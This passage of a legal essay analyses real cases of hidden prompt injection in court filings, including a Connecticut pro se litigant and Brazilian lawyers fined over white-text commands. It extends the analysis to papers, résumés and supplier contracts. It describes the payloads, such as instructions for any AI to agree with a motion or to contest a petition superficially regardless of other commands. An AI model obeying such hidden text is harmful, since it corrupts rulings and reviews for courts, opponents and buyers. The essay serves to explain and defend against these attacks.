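Borrowed text is the hardest of these cases to judge. Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026) warns that downloaded templates and other people's drafts can carry a command into a lawyer's own filing. The article promotes a detector made by InteliLaw, which stands to gain from the warning, but a recent case shows that the question does arise.

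On 30 September 2026, Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court fined a lawyer R$5,000 over a hidden line in a filing. According to Folha Popular's *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*, the lawyer said he had received the document ready-made from another lawyer and only filed it. Moraes did not accept ignorance as an excuse. The line was an instruction to the model to refuse GPT's commands, not a request for a favourable ruling, so its purpose is less obvious than in most cases.

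A court can hold a lawyer responsible for whatever he files. A buyer usually wants to know whether it can trust the supplier, so the supplier's explanation matters if the file's history supports it. The buyer should ask a neutral question, such as where the paragraph came from, and request the earlier drafts. It should not explain how it found the passage, because that would help the supplier hide the next one.

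Sometimes a rival may have planted the text. Bush and Gray point out that in US patent practice, a third party can submit earlier publications directly into an applicant's file, and a competitor that wants the patent's claims narrowed has a motive to plant text in those publications. For the same reason, a buyer that receives documents through brokers or subcontractors should find out who supplied the affected page.

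### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

The Connecticut decision on white text shows what a court can do when it finds a hidden passage that had no effect. Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing New York Bariatric Group over health records. The chief clerk had denied his request for a default, a ruling against a defendant who fails to respond in time. On 24 July 2026, Elliott filed a further motion for default containing instructions in white 3-point type for any AI model reading the document to agree with the filing and work towards reversing the clerk's denial. A second filing that day contained a shorter version.

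Reports disagree about who found the hidden text. 404 Media credits someone working for the court, whereas Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026) and Bush and Gray credit Judge Walter Spader Jr., who was reading the filings on paper. In its order, the court wrote that "the Court" identified the text, which usually means the judge, so it was more likely Spader. Either way, a person noticed odd white space, which appeared because white type takes up room on the page even though it can't be seen.

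On 31 July the judge ordered Elliott to explain himself at a hearing on 4 August and warned him about concealed text. Elliott then hid a joke in another filing. On the morning of the hearing, he hid a greeting in one document and a video link in another. Kumar and Kumar (2026), in *When the Filing Talks to the Machine*, call the video a horror film, but 404 Media identifies it as a SpongeBob SquarePants scene featuring the vampire Nosferatu. Elliott had told the judge only that it was a Nosferatu video, and the judge hadn't clicked on it.

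Spader issued his decision on 6 August. Connecticut's new AI rule, in force since June, requires people who file documents to verify what their own AI tools produce, but it does not cover text meant to corrupt someone else's tool. Spader therefore relied on the court's inherent authority over its proceedings and on the much older duty of candour.

Berman, in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes Spader's reasoning at length. A filing is addressed to both the court and the opponent, and both must be able to trust that they are seeing what the author wrote. Spader compared a hidden instruction to an ex parte communication, in which one side addresses the judge without the other side's knowledge. He added that Elliott could have addressed any AI reader in plain, visible words, and treated the decision to hide the instruction as evidence of bad purpose.

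The hidden text had not affected any ruling. The court does not use AI to review filings, and, as a summary on Mondaq notes, Spader had denied the motion after reading a printed copy. He held that the attempt was wrong in itself, just as a concealed falsehood is wrong even if its target never reads it. The instruction was also aimed at any tool that the defendant's lawyers or other readers might use. Spader did not object to AI in general, and had used Google's Gemini to translate a Brazilian ruling for the decision and Westlaw's AI features to check his authorities.

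Elliott must now file on paper, in person. His case continues, and he paid no fine. Kumar and Kumar quote the judge's remark that the conduct might have earned a "no harm, no foul" sanction the first time, but called for a firmer response after a warning. The decision therefore gives limited support to punishing a single hidden passage severely. It is also an unpublished trial court ruling, which other courts don't have to follow.

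Elliott told 404 Media that the sanction was unfair and that a clerk might still scan pale grey text from a paper filing. He has a point about grey text, because Murray's character-recognition software could read type that was almost white, though pure white type would not show on a printed page. Neither 404 Media nor the lawyers' accounts mention an appeal.

### The Parauapebas labour case

The Brazilian ruling that Spader cited came from a court that did use AI. A machine operator on a farm in the state of Pará had sued his employer for overtime and other payments. TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA* reports that his two lawyers put an instruction in the opening petition in white text on a white background. The instruction told AI to contest the petition superficially and leave the documents unchallenged, regardless of any other command.

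Brazil's labour courts use Galileu, a generative AI system that helps judges and staff analyse filings and draft rulings. In one case, Galileu raised an alert and blocked suspicious content. The court then changed the font colour to reveal the hidden words, according to *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026). After a human check, the judge penalised the lawyers but still granted part of their client's claim.

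The ruling, which Bush and Gray date to 12 May 2026, came from the Third Labour Court in Parauapebas, Brazil. This is a trial court, so the ruling does not have an appeal court's backing. Mondaq wrongly attributes it to the Eighth Regional Labor Court, which covers that region.

Some reports say the target was the court's own AI system, but the wording better fits one used by the employer's lawyers, since the defendant is the one who contests a petition. The judge thought the petitioner's lawyers wanted either a weak defence from the employer's AI or a compromised draft judgment from the court's.

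The judge fined the lawyers 10% of the amount claimed, half the legal maximum. Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial* puts the fine at R$84,250.08. The lawyers are jointly liable, and the money goes to the federal government. The judge accepted that the text had done no concrete harm, but wanted to protect the credibility of the courts' tools. Jornal do Tocantins' *Comando oculto* quotes his view that inserting a hidden command is not part of defending a client. The Mato Grosso section of the Brazilian bar, OAB/MT, lists the legal basis as articles 5 and 77 of the Code of Civil Procedure, combined with article 769 of the labour code.

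He did not punish the client, because writing a petition is the lawyers' job. By contrast, Estado de Minas reports that a panel of Brazil's Superior Court of Justice fined a municipality 10% of the value of its case, even though its attorney had signed the filing. That court's president has also ordered staff to certify such attempts in the case record, which preserves the evidence for anyone who deals with the author later.

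The Pará bar suspended both lawyers for 30 days as a precaution and opened disciplinary proceedings. One of them said she was a former partner of the other, worked in different areas of law and had no access to the case file before the ruling. If that is true, a joint fine punished someone who did not know about the text. Veja's *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial* reports that the lawyers contest the punishment and expect to overturn it, but mentions no appeal ruling.

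In a similar case in the state of Paraíba, an appeal judge refused a lawyer's urgent request in June to suspend fines totalling R$32,800, according to PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026). The fines stayed in force for the time being, but the judge did not make a final decision on whether they were right.

A fine of 10% of the claim is a weaker deterrent than it looks. If the whole claim depended on the passage, the fine would be a tenth of the gain, so the attempt would pay unless discovery was at least ten times as likely as success. But the lawyers would keep only part of the claim. If their fee were 30% of it (an invented figure), discovery would only have to be three times as likely as success. The suspension and the publicity add to the penalty.

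### Audits, protection and traps

The people who wrote these documents offered explanations that a buyer may hear too. Elliott called his text an audit. Some of the court's orders contained only the word "DENIED", and he said he wanted to know whether anyone was reading his filings. He told 404 Media that if the court used no AI, nobody would ever find the text, and if it did, the text would reveal this.

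Both halves of the argument fail. The court used no AI, and the judge found the hidden text. If an AI system had obeyed it, Elliott would have received a favourable ruling, but he could not have distinguished that from a favourable ruling a human judge might have given him. A neutral marker phrase would be better evidence of AI use, but a one-word order has no room for one. Any hidden test of such orders has to change the ruling, so this audit was also an attempt to win. Elliott could have openly asked the court whether it used AI.

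The lawyers in Parauapebas instructed the AI to respond superficially and not to challenge the documents, which would have weakened the other side's case. They said they were trying to protect their client from the AI itself, but if they had meant to prevent errors, they would have told it to read carefully.

Nikkei found hidden requests for praise in preprints, which some researchers defended as a trap for reviewers who break rules against AI use. A trap should reveal who broke the rule and work just as well if the author gains nothing from it. The table applies both tests to four kinds of hidden text.

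| Hidden text | Who gains if a model obeys | Does obedience reveal AI use? |
|---|---|---|
| Elliott's instruction to agree with his motion | Elliott | Hardly, because a judge might also agree |
| An author's request for a favourable review | The author | Hardly, because human reviewers also praise papers |
| An author's request for a marker phrase, with no other change | Nobody directly | Yes, if the phrase is unusual |
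| An organiser's request for a marker phrase | The conference | Yes, if the phrase is unusual |

An author who hides a marker phrase may still gain indirectly, since she can use it to attack only the reviews she dislikes. Organisers have no stake in any particular paper and are responsible for enforcing the rules on reviewing, so the prompts they hid in papers sent to NeurIPS 2026 reviewers are easier to defend than a phrase hidden by an author.

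Test phrases that organisers hide in papers remain open to objection. Sören Auer complains that such a trap presumes bad faith. By Spader's reasoning, the phrases are also secret messages inside a document that readers take to be somebody else's work. Hidden text can also confuse people who don't use a language model, such as a blind reviewer whose screen reader speaks every word in the file. Organisers could partly meet these objections by announcing that papers may contain test phrases, without revealing where. They should also record each insertion so that nobody blames the author for it.

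An announcement might also catch fewer reviewers, because some would search for the phrase. But if the aim is to stop reviewers from using chatbots, deterring them is a success too.

### Rules for papers and job applications

ICLR treats hidden instructions aimed at AI reviewers as misconduct under its 2026 rules. An editor there can cite a rule that predates the submission, which Spader could not do. The editor still has to establish who inserted the instructions and what they were.

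Job applicants have no comparable professional code. Bush and Gray note that lawyers' special duties don't apply to applicants, although hidden text might still support a fraud claim. In practice the penalty is rejection, which the employer alone decides. The employer can make that decision fairer by stating in the job advertisement that software reads applications, that concealed text is not allowed and that a person will check every flag.

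The response should also depend on what the applicant hid. An instruction to rank her first does not describe her experience, but a hidden list of skills may be accurate. If it is, she has tried to game the search without lying about her abilities. The employer can judge only the visible résumé and ask her about the hidden list at interview.

### When a supplier does it

The law on contracts is much less developed. Bush and Gray suggest that people who aren't lawyers could face claims for fraud, unfair competition or improper computer access, but they cite no case in which a company won such a claim over a contract. The court decisions apply poorly to a supplier negotiating a sale, because they rest on a court's power over its own proceedings and on duties that litigants owe to it.

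A fraud claim generally requires a false statement, a victim who relied on it and a resulting loss. The kind of passage therefore matters:

- A false claim that both sides' lawyers approved the service levels is a statement of fact, so it gives the buyer the most familiar kind of case.
- An order to answer "yes" asserts nothing. The buyer would have to argue that hiding the order, or writing it to mislead the tool, was itself a deception.
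- Last year's uptime figures may be accurate, so the buyer would have to show that the supplier arranged them to mislead.

Reliance is harder to prove because the purchasing manager never read the passage and relied only on her tool's "yes". The law is unsettled on whether a company can rely on a statement that only its software has read. The supplier will also argue that the buyer could have read the contract, which plainly contained no measurable commitment.

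To show that the passage caused the loss, the buyer needs the saved file, the logs and the version of the tool it used. If the hostile document gets a "yes" in nine runs out of ten and the clean copy in none, the buyer has much better evidence than a single pair of answers would provide. This comparison may be impossible if the vendor has since replaced the model. A buyer that discovers the passage before signing has lost only a few hours of a lawyer's time, so an attempt like the one Spader sanctioned may leave it with no claim worth pursuing.

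If the buyer claims improper computer access, the supplier can reply that the buyer invited it to send the file. It is also unclear whether hidden words become part of a signed contract, particularly if the parties signed a printed copy where the words were invisible.

The buyer can reduce this uncertainty in its standard terms. These could say that only text visible on the page forms part of the agreement, and have each party promise that it has included no text meant to influence the other's review software. The terms would need an exception for searchable scans and accessibility descriptions, and could let the buyer terminate and recover its costs if the other party breaks that promise. No court appears to have tested such a clause, but suing for breach of a written promise should be simpler than suing for fraud. The promise takes effect only on signature, so a buyer that invites bids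 should put the same rule in its bidding conditions.

Like the supplier's lawyer, the buyer's lawyers have professional duties. Bush and Gray warn that the buyer's lawyers may fall short of their duties of competence and supervision if they fail to screen incoming documents or verify important AI output.

Before signing, the buyer's strongest remedy is its freedom to refuse. It can end the negotiation, or ask the supplier to delete the passage and promise a specific uptime figure instead. If the supplier agrees, the buyer gets the commitment that the passage was meant to fake, and if not, the buyer learns that the supplier won't make it.
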